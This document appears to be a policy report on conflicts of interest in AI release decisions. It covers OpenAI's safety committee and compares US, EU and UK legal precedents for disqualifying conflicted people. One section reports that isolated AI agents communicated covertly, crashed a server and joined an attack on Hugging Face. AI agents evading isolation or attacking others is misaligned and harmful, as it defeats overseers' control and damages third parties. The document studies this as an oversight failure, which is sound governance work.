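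Both routes apply to the nonprofit's board, not the company's staff. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general can still influence the company indirectly. They could intervene if the nonprofit's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee let a dangerous release through for commercial reasons. That seems a reasonable reading of the directors' duties, but it comes from advocates who want strong oversight, and a judge might give the directors more latitude. Even if a court removed Altman from the nonprofit board, he would still be chief executive of the company.

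The nonprofit itself also has a financial conflict, which replacing its directors would not remove. In the restructuring, it received 26% of the company and a warrant for more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could bias the committee towards speed. A director who sits only on the nonprofit board might not gain personally, but would still be protecting a charity whose budget depends on the company's growth.

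### The committee's record

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is the May 2026 testimony of its chair, Kolter, in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He also said its requests for information had held up releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, counts this as compliance with clause 11. The testimony is encouraging, but Kolter was describing his own committee. The public does not know why the committee asked for either delay, or whether the models were safer as a result.

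OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test, because the danger arose during internal testing, well before any release. The warning signs built up over two months:

- From 12 May, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another were communicating on an improvised message board.
- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
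- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.
- Days later, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI made the connection, according to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster.

Continuing the evaluation after 27 June and resuming it on 7 July were both safety decisions, but there is no public evidence that anyone told the committee about them. If nobody did, its approval right could not have helped, however independent its chair was. If the committee knew and let the testing continue, its judgment was at fault. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents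 by 11 September, and that OpenAI had not answered a question about his view from the news site TechCrunch.

The breach is only weak evidence for a power to remove conflicted people. No public evidence shows that the responders who advised against stopping the evaluation were thinking about a bonus or shares. They may have misread what they saw, and a disinterested person with the same information could have made the same mistake. The breach is better evidence that an oversight committee needs a reliable way to hear about problems.

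In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that OpenAI's nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

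A committee without staff relies on the company to decide what is worth reporting, much as the four remaining members in the hypothetical case rely on their chair's account of the model. Under Clause 13, however, the company must supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requires, free of charge, and the nonprofit board's view prevails if the two disagree. If the committee lacks help, the nonprofit's directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the company's board, may not have insisted on it.

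### New directors and the one-year deadline

*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY in July 2026. Both men joined both boards, increasing the overlap. Not For Private Gain objected that their companies are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. This is a milder conflict than a large shareholding, since a bank that uses OpenAI's models would also suffer if they proved unsafe. Still, under clause 15 the company's board decides whether the relationship matters.

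Other directors have larger outside interests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics one year after the restructuring, Altman holds more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo also hold equity in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. These conflicts mainly concern purchasing, but they could also affect safety decisions if slowing down training meant buying fewer chips.

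OpenAI appointed its second nonprofit-only director on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. The new director, Paul Christiano, is an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, announced that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors are now not members of the company's board.

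Christiano plainly satisfies Delaware's version of the rule, which requires two such directors, including the committee's chair. California's version is less clear because Clause 14 requires at least one "current" nonprofit director, besides the chair, to serve only on that board. If "current" means in office when the parties signed, an existing director should have left the company's board, and a newcomer does not count. It is more natural to read the clause as intended to secure two separate directors by the deadline, and even the critics behind the report card accept that Christiano's appointment satisfied it.

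Christiano's appointment to the board also led to a recusal, but from his government work rather than from decisions at OpenAI. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the U.S. government body that evaluates frontier models. According to the Foundation, he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and from everything related to OpenAI. The government will therefore lose some of his expertise on every developer's models.

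Clause 17 requires the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The clause sets no specific date, but critics expected the first report around late October 2026 because the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. There was no clear sign of one by late November. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, what resources it has and which directors count as independent.

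OpenAI has answered some of the criticism. The Foundation described Christiano's appointment as building on the commitments to the two states when it announced it, and Taylor said the appointment would strengthen the committee's work. On 16 November the company described a pilot in which four outside organisations, including the evaluator METR, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Outside assessors could give the committee better information, but they do not replace staff who work for the committee.

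### California's lawsuit

Also on 16 November, Bonta sued the Foundation and the for-profit company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and he is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. He based the case on these general laws, not charity law, and they let him sue the company itself, which the memorandum does not bind.

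In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, Bonta blames the attack on an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. That is close to alleging a role conflict across the whole company. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, while admitting that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If he is right, the quarterly meetings and "timely information" promised in clause 18 did not give him what he needed.

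OpenAI disputes this. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's business practices, which could in principle include a recusal rule for people who decide whether testing continues. To obtain such a rule, he would probably have to show that their conflicts contributed to the unsafe testing, and little public evidence of that has emerged from the breach so far.

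## Deciding which conflicts disqualify

A regulator that excludes conflicted people needs a rule to distinguish disqualifying conflicts from the ordinary interest every employee has in the company doing well. Some existing laws base disqualification on what a person owns or stands to earn, and others on the person's other duties. Neither kind requires proof of bad behaviour. At an AI developer, a financial test with a low threshold would exclude nearly everyone, because most staff hold equity. A test based on duties would exclude fewer people and be easier to check, but it would allow a safety officer to hold a fortune in company shares.

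### Tests based on money

The strictest of these tests is a criminal law for American government employees. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (United States Code, Section 208, 2009 edition) prohibits officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or a prospective employer count as the official's own.

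The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2021) defines a particular matter as deliberation, decision or action focused on specific people or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. A regulation that applies only to meat-packing companies is a particular matter, so an official with a large holding in a meat packer must stay out of it. The same official can work on a change to the safety rules for all American employers, because that is too broad to be a particular matter. A particular matter disqualifies an official only if it has a direct and predictable effect on the official's interest, which the government's ethics guidance on *18 U.S.C. § 208* describes as a close causal link.

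There are several exceptions:

- Officials may act despite owning up to $15,000 of publicly traded stock in the companies affected. The limit was $5,000 until the Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002).
- Whoever is responsible for the official's appointment can waive the ban in advance, in writing, if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity.
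- For temporary members of advisory committees, the government can also grant a waiver if its need for the person outweighs the potential conflict.
- Government pay is exempt. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014), officials may work hard in the hope of a performance bonus, but may not make decisions that individually affect their own pay.

The chair of the hypothetical release committee would fail this test. The release vote concerns one company's product, and the chair's $300,000 bonus depends directly on the outcome. The exemption for pay wouldn't help, because a chair who votes to ship is voting to trigger the bonus. The chair's $20 million of equity is also more than 1,300 times the $15,000 limit.

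However, section 208 would need changes before it could work inside a company. Giving advice counts as participation under the section, so the chair could not brief the other four members, and the committee would lose the chair's expertise. A regulator could avoid this with a waiver like the one for advisory committees, certifying that the committee needs the chair's knowledge and letting the chair answer questions without voting.

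Section 208 also treats an organisation's financial interests as belonging to anyone who works for it. In government, this stops officials from helping an outside body that also employs them. At an AI developer, it would disqualify all staff, including those who own no shares, from every release decision.

The American rules for publicly funded medical research have a lower threshold but milder consequences. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2018), researchers must tell their institution about a related interest in a listed company if their shares in it and its payments to them over the past year together exceed $5,000. If the company is unlisted, they must disclose any equity. A 2011 revision lowered the general threshold from $10,000, according to Policy & Medicine's *National Institutes of Health Final Rule on Conflict of Interest Summary* (2011).

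After a researcher discloses an interest, the institution decides whether it could "directly and significantly" affect the research. If so, the institution must adopt a management plan before spending the grant. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) lists options including publicising the interest, appointing an independent monitor, selling the shares, and disqualifying the researcher from all or part of the project. If the funding agency finds the plan inadequate, it can impose conditions or suspend the funding.

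For the chair, a developer might write a plan that cancels the bonus, lets the chair give a briefing but not vote, and has an outside monitor check which test results the chair presents. Such a plan is more precise than a ban, but the company writes it, and a company in a hurry may decide that disclosure is enough. An AI regulator would also usually have no grant to suspend, so the law would need to provide another penalty.

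A bigger problem with copying the research rules is that they exclude pay from the researcher's own institution, and shares in it if it is a for-profit company. Under these rules, a scientist at a biotechnology company could run a publicly funded trial of the company's drug without disclosing their stock in the company. The rules deal mainly with outside interests, such as a professor's shares in a drug company. In an AI law, the same exclusion would exempt the chair's equity and bonus.

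### Tests based on roles

The quality-assurance rule for American nuclear plants protects independence through authority and reporting lines, and contains no shareholding test. Criterion I of Appendix B, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, requires the people who check, audit and inspect safety-related work to have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that someone carries them out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". In training slides, the nuclear regulator, the NRC (2009), presents these requirements as the independence of the quality-assurance function.

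A head of research who must meet a launch date is not independent of schedule. Whether that disqualifies them from chairing the committee depends on the committee's purpose. The chair is disqualified if the committee exists to check other people's work. If it exists to make the company's decision, the nuclear rule does not apply, because it protects the independence of inspectors and does not restrict managers. The developer could then comply by giving a separate safety lead a direct line to senior management, and the chair would keep the vote. Owning $20 million of shares would not disqualify that safety lead.

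The European Union applies a similar idea to data protection officers, who monitor how an organisation handles personal data. Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an officer to have other duties as long as they don't create a conflict of interests. The leading case on what counts as a conflict is *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

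In 2015 X-FAB, a German company, appointed the chair of its works council, the body that represents employees, as its data protection officer. In December 2017 it dismissed him from that post at the request of Thuringia's state data protection authority. He sued to get the post back and won in two lower courts. The Court of Justice then held that a data protection officer cannot have duties that involve deciding the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because the officer has to review those choices independently. National courts must apply this test case by case, looking at the organisation's structure and policies.

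In June 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that the posts of works council chair and data protection officer were incompatible, and that the conflict justified dismissing the chair as data protection officer (Bundesarbeitsgericht, *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter*, 2023). A works council decides how to process personal data for its own work, and its chair represents the council. The court left open whether an ordinary council member could have been the officer, according to a press release (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2023).

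The X-FAB officer's conflict came entirely from his duties, not from money. A regulator got him removed from his oversight post because of that conflict, but it took five and a half years after his dismissal to establish that the regulator had been right.

Regulators can also fine the company. In Berlin, the data protection officer of a retail group's subsidiary was also managing director of two companies that processed data for it, so he was supposed to monitor work that he ran. The city's data protection authority (DPA) warned the subsidiary in 2021, found the arrangement unchanged in 2022 and fined it €525,000. The fine was not yet final when it was announced in Berlin DPA's *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer* (2022). The authority had increased it because the subsidiary knowingly kept the officer in post for almost a year after the warning, and reduced it because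 the subsidiary cooperated and ended the violation during the proceedings.

Other fines have been much smaller. Mondaq's *Austrian company fined for appointing MD as DPO* describes a €5,000 penalty for a medical laboratory company that made its managing director its data protection officer. The officer's reporting line can also be a problem. Toyota Bank Polska received a €132,000 fine in January 2025, partly for placing its officer under the director of IT security, according to Mondaq's *Conflict of interest and the data protection officer under the GDPR*.

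An AI law modelled on Article 38 would stop the head of research from serving as the independent check on how the company trains and releases models. But like the nuclear rule, it would not stop the head of research from voting on a release as one of the company's decision-makers. To prevent that, the law would have to bar people who run research or product development from voting on releases.

Companies could abuse role tests by claiming that an awkward safety officer has a conflict in order to get rid of them. Article 38 of the GDPR prohibits companies from dismissing or penalising data protection officers for doing their job. The Court of Justice allowed Germany to go further and require just cause for any dismissal, but not to protect an officer who can no longer act independently because of a conflict. An AI law would likewise need to protect safety officers from dismissal while allowing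 the removal of those whose conflicts prevent them from acting independently.

### Measuring the chair's stake

A large shareholding does not necessarily mean that a particular decision matters much to its owner, since most of its value may not depend on that decision. A better measure would be:

*Personal stake = equity × expected proportional change in the company's value caused by the decision + any payment contingent on the decision*

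Suppose releasing the model is expected to raise the company's value by 2%. The chair's stake is then $20 million × 2% + $300,000, or $700,000. These figures are illustrative, and the 2% is the least certain.

| Expected change in company value | Effect on the chair's equity | Stake including the $300,000 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| −2% | −$400,000 | −$100,000 |
| 0% | $0 | $300,000 |
| 0.5% | $100,000 | $400,000 |
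| 2% | $400,000 | $700,000 |
| 5% | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 |

The chair's stake is zero if the release is expected to lower the company's value by 1.5%, and the chair gains from delay if the expected drop is larger. The expected change already includes the chance of a disaster. A release that adds 3% if it goes well but has a 1% chance of destroying the company also raises its expected value by about 2%. Two releases can therefore give the chair the same stake even though one is far more dangerous to the public.

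The formula would make a poor legal test because nobody knows in advance how much a release will move the share price, and lawyers could argue for months about whether 1% or 3% was the right estimate. But it shows why a regulator might treat bonuses and equity differently. The company's records give the exact size of the bonus, and the chair receives it whatever happens to the share price. A flat ban on launch bonuses for anyone with a vote would therefore be easy to apply.

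The sum also leaves out the chair's role, reputation and beliefs, and any loyalty to colleagues who spent a year building the model. And $700,000 probably matters less to someone with $20 million than to someone with a mortgage and no savings. Studies of bias can help show how much financial interests distort judgment. A regulator deciding a case can at least verify a shareholding, but not loyalty or belief.

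### When nearly everyone holds equity

The $5,000 and $15,000 thresholds suit people who don't work for the company in question, but they make little sense at a developer that pays its staff partly in shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected for Anthropic, $15,000 is one hundred-millionth of the company, and many employees who own shares probably hold more than that.

Suppose the other four members of the invented committee also hold equity, and the release should again raise the company's value by 2%. The table compares four possible tests:

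- a holding above $15,000;
- a stake above $50,000;
- a stake above 10% of annual salary;
- responsibility for research or product development.

| Member | Equity | Annual salary | Stake | Tests that exclude this member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair, head of research | $20 million | $1.4 million | $700,000 | All four |
| Head of product | $5 million | $1.25 million | $100,000 | Holding, stake, role |
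| Head of security | $2 million | $320,000 | $40,000 | Holding, share of salary |
| Safety lead | $500,000 | $400,000 | $10,000 | Holding |
| Company lawyer | $50,000 | $250,000 | $1,000 | Holding |

The $15,000 limit on holdings would leave nobody to vote. The $50,000 limit on stakes leaves three members, but it depends on the disputed figure of 2% for how much the release would raise the company's value. If the rise is only 0.9%, the head of product's stake falls to $45,000 and that person can vote.

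A relative threshold accounts for the same sum mattering more to someone who earns less, but here it has the strange effect of excluding the head of security over $40,000 while accepting the head of product, who has $100,000 at stake but a higher allowance because of a higher salary. Comparing the stake with a person's total wealth does not solve this. If all of a founder's wealth is in company shares, a 2% rise in the share price is worth 2% of that wealth whether the founder has $1 million or $10 billion. The regulator would also have to examine every member's private finances.

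The company could instead change how it pays people. Cancelling launch bonuses for voting members would be easy. Removing equity is harder, because talented people expect it, and even OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness offered it. The company could pay its safety staff in cash, or let them sell their shares and put the money into a diversified fund. It could also make them hold their shares for several years after they leave. They would then share in the losses if a harm emerged late, but they would still profit from the company's growth.

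Outside members could vote without holding equity. But someone has to pay them, and a member who wants to be reappointed may hesitate to block a launch even if the fee is fixed. Appointing members for a single long term would reduce that pressure. Outsiders would still depend on staff for information, as the directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee do.

American ethics rules treat a salary more leniently than shares in some settings. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a chemist employed by a large drug company may serve on a government committee that advises on standards for AIDS vaccine trials, even if the company is developing such a vaccine. But an engineer with $20,000 of stock in a defence contractor may not take part in committee matters affecting that contractor without a waiver or another exemption. An AI law could similarly allow a developer's employees to serve on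 a committee but limit the shares they hold.

The role test excludes the heads of research and product and leaves three members who know the company well. The regulator can apply it without valuing anyone's financial interests. The remaining members still own $2.55 million of equity between them, so the test reduces the financial conflict but doesn't eliminate it. Even so, combining a role test with a ban on launch bonuses looks more practical than a low limit on equity. Adding one or two outside members would help if the company could find qualified people.

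A regulator must also decide how much of this to specify in advance. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that regulators of frontier AI mostly begin with broad principles, supervise companies closely and add specific rules as they learn. Their reasons include immature safety practices and regulators' limited expertise, but neither prevents a regulator from banning launch bonuses. They accept that some requirements could be specific from the start, and a ban on these bonuses looks like a good candidate. A broader principle might suit unusual combinations of jobs, although the X-FAB case shows that a company and its employee may wait a long time to learn what such a principle means.

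### Interests that favour delay, and strong opinions

Some people gain if a model is not released. If an outside committee member owns $5 million of shares in a rival, and a delay is expected to raise the rival's value by 1%, the member stands to gain $50,000 by voting against release. Section 208 covers this kind of interest too, since it applies to disapproval as well as approval.

In the government's own example, an industry representative on an advisory panel may discuss a company's application to sell an artificial eye lens even if she works for a competitor and owns its stock. This is allowed only because the Code of Federal Regulations exempts non-voting representatives. A consumer representative with $30,000 of stock in the applicant would need a waiver. Paul Christiano's recusal from his government work also treats a tie to a competitor as a conflict, because it extends to the models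 of OpenAI's rivals.

It seems better for a regulator to treat financial interests the same way whether they favour release or delay. A dangerous release could hurt the public, and although an unnecessary delay might mostly hurt the company, it can also deny people a useful model or help a rival with weaker safeguards catch up. A rule that covered only interests in favour of release would also make it easier for the company to portray the regulator as hostile.

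None of the four legal tests treats a belief about risk as a conflict, whether the person thinks advanced AI could kill everyone or thinks the danger is exaggerated. American courts are also reluctant to disqualify officials for their views. In *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979), a federal appeals court held that an official making a general regulation should step aside only if there is clear and convincing evidence of an "unalterably closed mind".

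There are good reasons not to disqualify people for their views on AI risk. Nearly everyone qualified to judge a frontier model already has such views, so excluding people with strong ones would remove much of the available expertise. It would also let the regulator influence the outcome by deciding which views are extreme, and in the United States it could violate the First Amendment. However, beliefs may affect a vote more than money does. A committee whose members all think the company must win the AI race might approve too much even if none of them owned shares. Appointing people with a mix of views would probably address this better than disqualification.

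A job or a promise can turn an opinion into a conflict. If a member works for an industry lobby or a group that campaigns to halt AI development, the regulator can treat the job as a competing duty without judging the employer's views. A member who has promised investors to vote for a launch, or promised campaigners to vote against it, is no longer free to decide based on the evidence.

### How the regulator would find out

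The developer already has most of the evidence about financial conflicts, because it granted the equity and wrote the bonus letter. But it may know nothing about a member's shares in a rival, a spouse's investments or a job offer from a supplier, so the regulator would need personal declarations as well as company records.

The medical research rules show how reporting could work. Institutions must give the funding agency the researcher's name and role, the nature and approximate value of the interest, the reason it creates a conflict and the main points of the management plan. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they must also post senior researchers' conflicts on a website or disclose them within five business days of a request. If a researcher reports a new interest during a project, the institution has 60 days to review it. That would be too slow for a committee that votes within days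 of receiving test results, so an AI law would need to require a fresh declaration before each vote.

Penalties for hiding an interest have to be large enough to deter people from doing it. American officials pay a $200 fee if their public financial disclosure report is more than 30 days late. The maximum civil penalty for wilfully falsifying or failing to file one is $75,540, under the Office of Government Ethics' *2025 Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustments for Ethics in Government Act Violations* (2025). That is about a ninth of the chair's $700,000 stake, so it might not deter the chair even if they were certain to be caught. Making the chair forfeit the bonus and rerunning the vote would remove more of the benefit of hiding the interest.

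Officials who act despite a financial interest also risk prosecution, but prosecutions are rare. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, listed only two under section 208 of Title 18 of the United States Code in a partial count for fiscal year 2026. The low number could mean that officials obey the law or that few violators get caught.

Role conflicts are easier to find. A regulator could require each developer to report who votes on releases, what other posts they hold and whom they report to, then inspect the developer to check the answers. The Berlin authority discovered through a second inspection that the company had ignored its warning. Without routine checks, a regulator may discover a conflict only after something goes wrong. Mondaq reports that in Estonia, the genetic testing company Asper Biogene was fined €85,000 after a data breach exposed sensitive information, and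 that €5,000 of the fine was for appointing a management board member as data protection officer.

When a medical research institution discovers a conflict that a researcher failed to disclose, it has 120 days to determine whether the conflict biased the work. If it finds bias, it must tell the funding agency and explain how it will limit the damage. A developer could similarly have the other committee members reconsider a release without the chair. If they changed the decision, the company could still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it could not recall one it had already published for anyone to download.

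## What an order can require

No AI law provides a model for an order against a conflicted person, but several older laws let American and British regulators decide who may hold certain posts. These laws differ mainly in what the regulator must prove. American bank regulators must prove misconduct to remove someone, while British financial regulators need only conclude that the person is unfit for the job. Under American competition law, which already applies to AI developers, the regulator need only show that one person holds two incompatible posts.

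### Removing a banker for misconduct

Section 1818(e) of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* lets a federal regulator remove a bank's directors, officers and employees and bar them from banking. The regulator has to establish all three of the following:

1. Misconduct: the person broke a law, a final order or a written agreement with the regulator, took part in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty of loyalty or care owed to the bank.
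2. Effect: because of the misconduct, the bank lost money or probably will, depositors' interests suffered or could suffer, or the person gained from it.
3. Culpability: the misconduct involved personal dishonesty, or it showed "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety and soundness.

A conflict of interest alone does not satisfy this test. Suppose an AI law copied the test, and the chair of the hypothetical release committee declared the $20 million of equity and the $300,000 bonus, followed the company's rules and voted for release. The chair would gain from the vote, but a gain counts only if it results from misconduct, and the chair committed none. If the chair had told the other members that no bonus existed, the regulator could probably prove all three parts of the test: a breach of duty, a $300,000 gain and dishonesty. The ground for removal would then be the lie rather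 than the conflict.

A harder case is a chair who discloses every conflict of interest and then keeps getting models approved for release despite bad test results. That might count as an unsafe practice and a continuing disregard for safety. But the regulator would have to prove that the releases were unsafe, and a power to remove conflicted personnel is meant to avoid that technical dispute.

A removal order bars a person from holding office in any federally insured bank or credit union, working for a federal bank regulator or voting for a bank's directors. It has no expiry date. The person can return to a particular bank only with written consent from both the agency that made the order and that bank's regulator, and the consent is public. An order can also be based on misconduct at another business, according to the enforcement manual of the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits.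 An equivalent AI law would let a regulator act on what someone did at a previous developer.

A milder power in the same part of the U.S. Code fits the chair's case better. When a regulator orders a bank to stop an unsafe practice or a breach of the law, it can also limit an individual's "activities or functions" without proving dishonesty or disregard. It could presumably use this power to bar a loan officer from handling loans to a relative's company, in effect a compulsory recusal. The regulator must still find an unsafe practice or a breach, or have reasonable cause to expect one. But if a bank's latest examination rates its management as less than satisfactory and the bank does not correct the problem, the regulator may treat that as an unsafe practice. Under a similar rule for AI, a poor rating for how a developer handles conflicts could justify an order against a named person.

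### Approving people in advance and banning the unfit

Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, can intervene before a person makes any decisions. Under section 59 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a firm must take reasonable care that nobody performs certain senior functions without a regulator's approval. These functions involve managing parts of the business that could have serious consequences for the firm or for "business or other interests" in the United Kingdom. The definition of managing includes "participating in the taking of decisions".

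If Parliament extended this definition to frontier developers, all five members of the hypothetical committee would probably need approval, as would the chief executive of OpenAI, who makes the company's release decisions. The regulator would then learn, before the committee's first vote, that its chair was also the head of research. British regulators can attach conditions to an approval, so a similar AI regulator could approve the head of research as a member on condition that they accepted no launch bonus. This seems easier than undoing a bonus arrangement later, because the company would know the condition before it promised anyone a bonus.

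Either regulator can withdraw an approval under section 63 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* if it considers the person no longer "fit and proper" for the function. At least once a year, the firm must consider whether there are grounds to withdraw each person's approval, and report any it finds. An AI developer with the same duty would have to reassess a safety lead who had taken on a product team since being approved.

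Section 56 of the act, *Prohibition orders*, goes further by letting either regulator ban an individual it considers unfit, even if that person never needed approval. The ban can range from one function at one class of firm to every function at every regulated firm. Breaching it is a criminal offence punishable by a fine, and firms must take reasonable care not to let a banned person perform the prohibited work. The ban lasts until the regulator changes or revokes it, and the banned person can ask for either.

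These powers are broader than the American bank test because the act does not require proof of loss or dishonesty. But they don't fit an ordinary conflict well. The regulators judge fitness mainly by honesty, competence and financial soundness, and a head of research who has declared a bonus may meet all three standards. Calling that person unfit would be inaccurate and could damage their career. Hiding a conflict can count against fitness, however. The FCA banned Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, over a misleading account of a personal relationship, not over the relationship itself.

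### Two posts that one person cannot hold

Section 8 of the Clayton Act (15 U.S.C. § 19), an American competition law from 1914, prohibits one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. It aims to stop rivals from coordinating or sharing secrets through a person they have in common, known as an interlocking director. Applying the rule requires no judgement about anyone's behaviour or character.

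The prohibition applies only above certain sizes. According to the FTC, the Federal Trade Commission, the two main thresholds for 2026 are $54,402,000 and $5,440,200. Each company's capital, surplus and undivided profits must exceed the larger figure. Three exceptions cover companies that barely compete:

- either company's competitive sales, meaning its sales in competition with the other, are below $5,440,200;
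- either company's competitive sales are below 2% of its total sales;
- both companies' competitive sales are below 4% of their total sales.

Someone who was eligible when a company chose them has a year to give up one of the posts if the companies later become competitors. Outside that grace period, the agency doesn't need to show that the overlap did any harm. A federal appeals court explained in *Protectoseal Company v. Barancik* (1973, published on OpenJurist) that Congress wanted "rather simple objective criteria" and did not want cases to depend on complex evidence about markets.

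After a hearing, the FTC can order a company to "rid itself of the directors" it chose unlawfully, but it rarely has to. Mondaq's *The Director Interlock Problem* describes a history of quiet settlements. Seven directors resigned from five boards in October 2022 after the Department of Justice raised concerns, and five more left four boards in March 2023. The formal order the FTC obtained in August 2023 was its first action under section 8 in about four decades. This suggests a simple test can work mostly through voluntary compliance, although resigning from a second board is much easier than leaving a full-time job.

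The Clayton Act already covers AI developers, since it applies to competing corporations in general and excludes only banks. In April 2024, a Justice Department official said the department was "on the lookout for AI competitors sharing board members", according to Bloomberg's *DOJ Is Scrutinizing Rival AI Companies That Share Board Members* (2024). The following January, the department and the FTC intervened in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk alleged that two people had unlawfully served on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Schwartz's *Disconnecting Companies* (2025), the agencies argued that a board observer can count as a director, and that a resignation may not end a case if the person retains a competitor's confidential information. They cited no earlier case for the point about resignations, but the concern is reasonable because people still know what they learned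 on a board after they leave it.

Venture capital firms are another likely target in AI, where the same investors often back several young companies. The Justice Department is increasingly examining investors whose representatives sit on the boards of competing companies, according to Cohen & Gresser's *Competition Matters* (2026).

Even so, the act would not cover many AI conflicts. Its exceptions depend on sales, so a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything falls outside the act. A technology company with $300 billion in annual sales could also share a director with a developer if less than $6 billion of those sales competed with the developer's. Among officers, the act covers only those chosen by the board, which may exclude a head of research. It does not cover shareholdings, so it would not disqualify an outside committee member who owned $5 million of a rival's shares.

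Banks have a separate law against interlocks. Under 12 U.S.C. § 1818(e)(2), a regulator can seek the removal of a bank officer or director who violates that law, and the regulator does not have to meet the three-part test for misconduct. Congress thus made removal easier when the problem was the combination of posts a person held.

### Company employees who certify aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft designs are safe, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. These employees act on the FAA's behalf when they approve a design, so their roles conflict from the start.

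The Boeing 737 MAX showed the weakness of this arrangement. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed. The U.S. House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had failed to give the agency important information.

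The committee also reported on a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016, during the aircraft's certification. Of the certifiers who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Those who replied may not have been typical, and feeling pressure does not mean that they approved anything they thought was unsafe. But their worry about reporting suggests that the FAA would not have learned of all the pressure from complaints alone.

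Congress changed the law in December 2020, and section 44741 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code now requires the FAA to approve each new certifier individually. The FAA has 30 days to decide and cannot delegate the choice back to the manufacturer. The minimum qualifications cover technical skill, knowledge, enforcement history and "good moral character", but not ownership of shares in the manufacturer. The FAA can withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate. The certifier can appeal within the agency but not to a court.

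The FAA has that freedom because the certifier exercises the FAA's own authority, which the FAA can take back. The members of an AI developer's release committee exercise the company's authority, so courts would probably expect a regulator to give better reasons for excluding one of them. The aviation rule would be a closer precedent for an AI law that had developers' employees certify models on the government's behalf.

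Under a companion provision, the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020), a supervisor at a manufacturer of large airliners can personally face a civil penalty for interfering with a certifier's work. Interference includes harassment, berating, threats, and the presence of other duties that conflict with certification, so the provision is effectively also a rule against role conflicts. Under a similar rule for AI developers, a head of research who made the safety lead responsible for the launch date might be liable for creating the conflict, while the safety lead kept the post.

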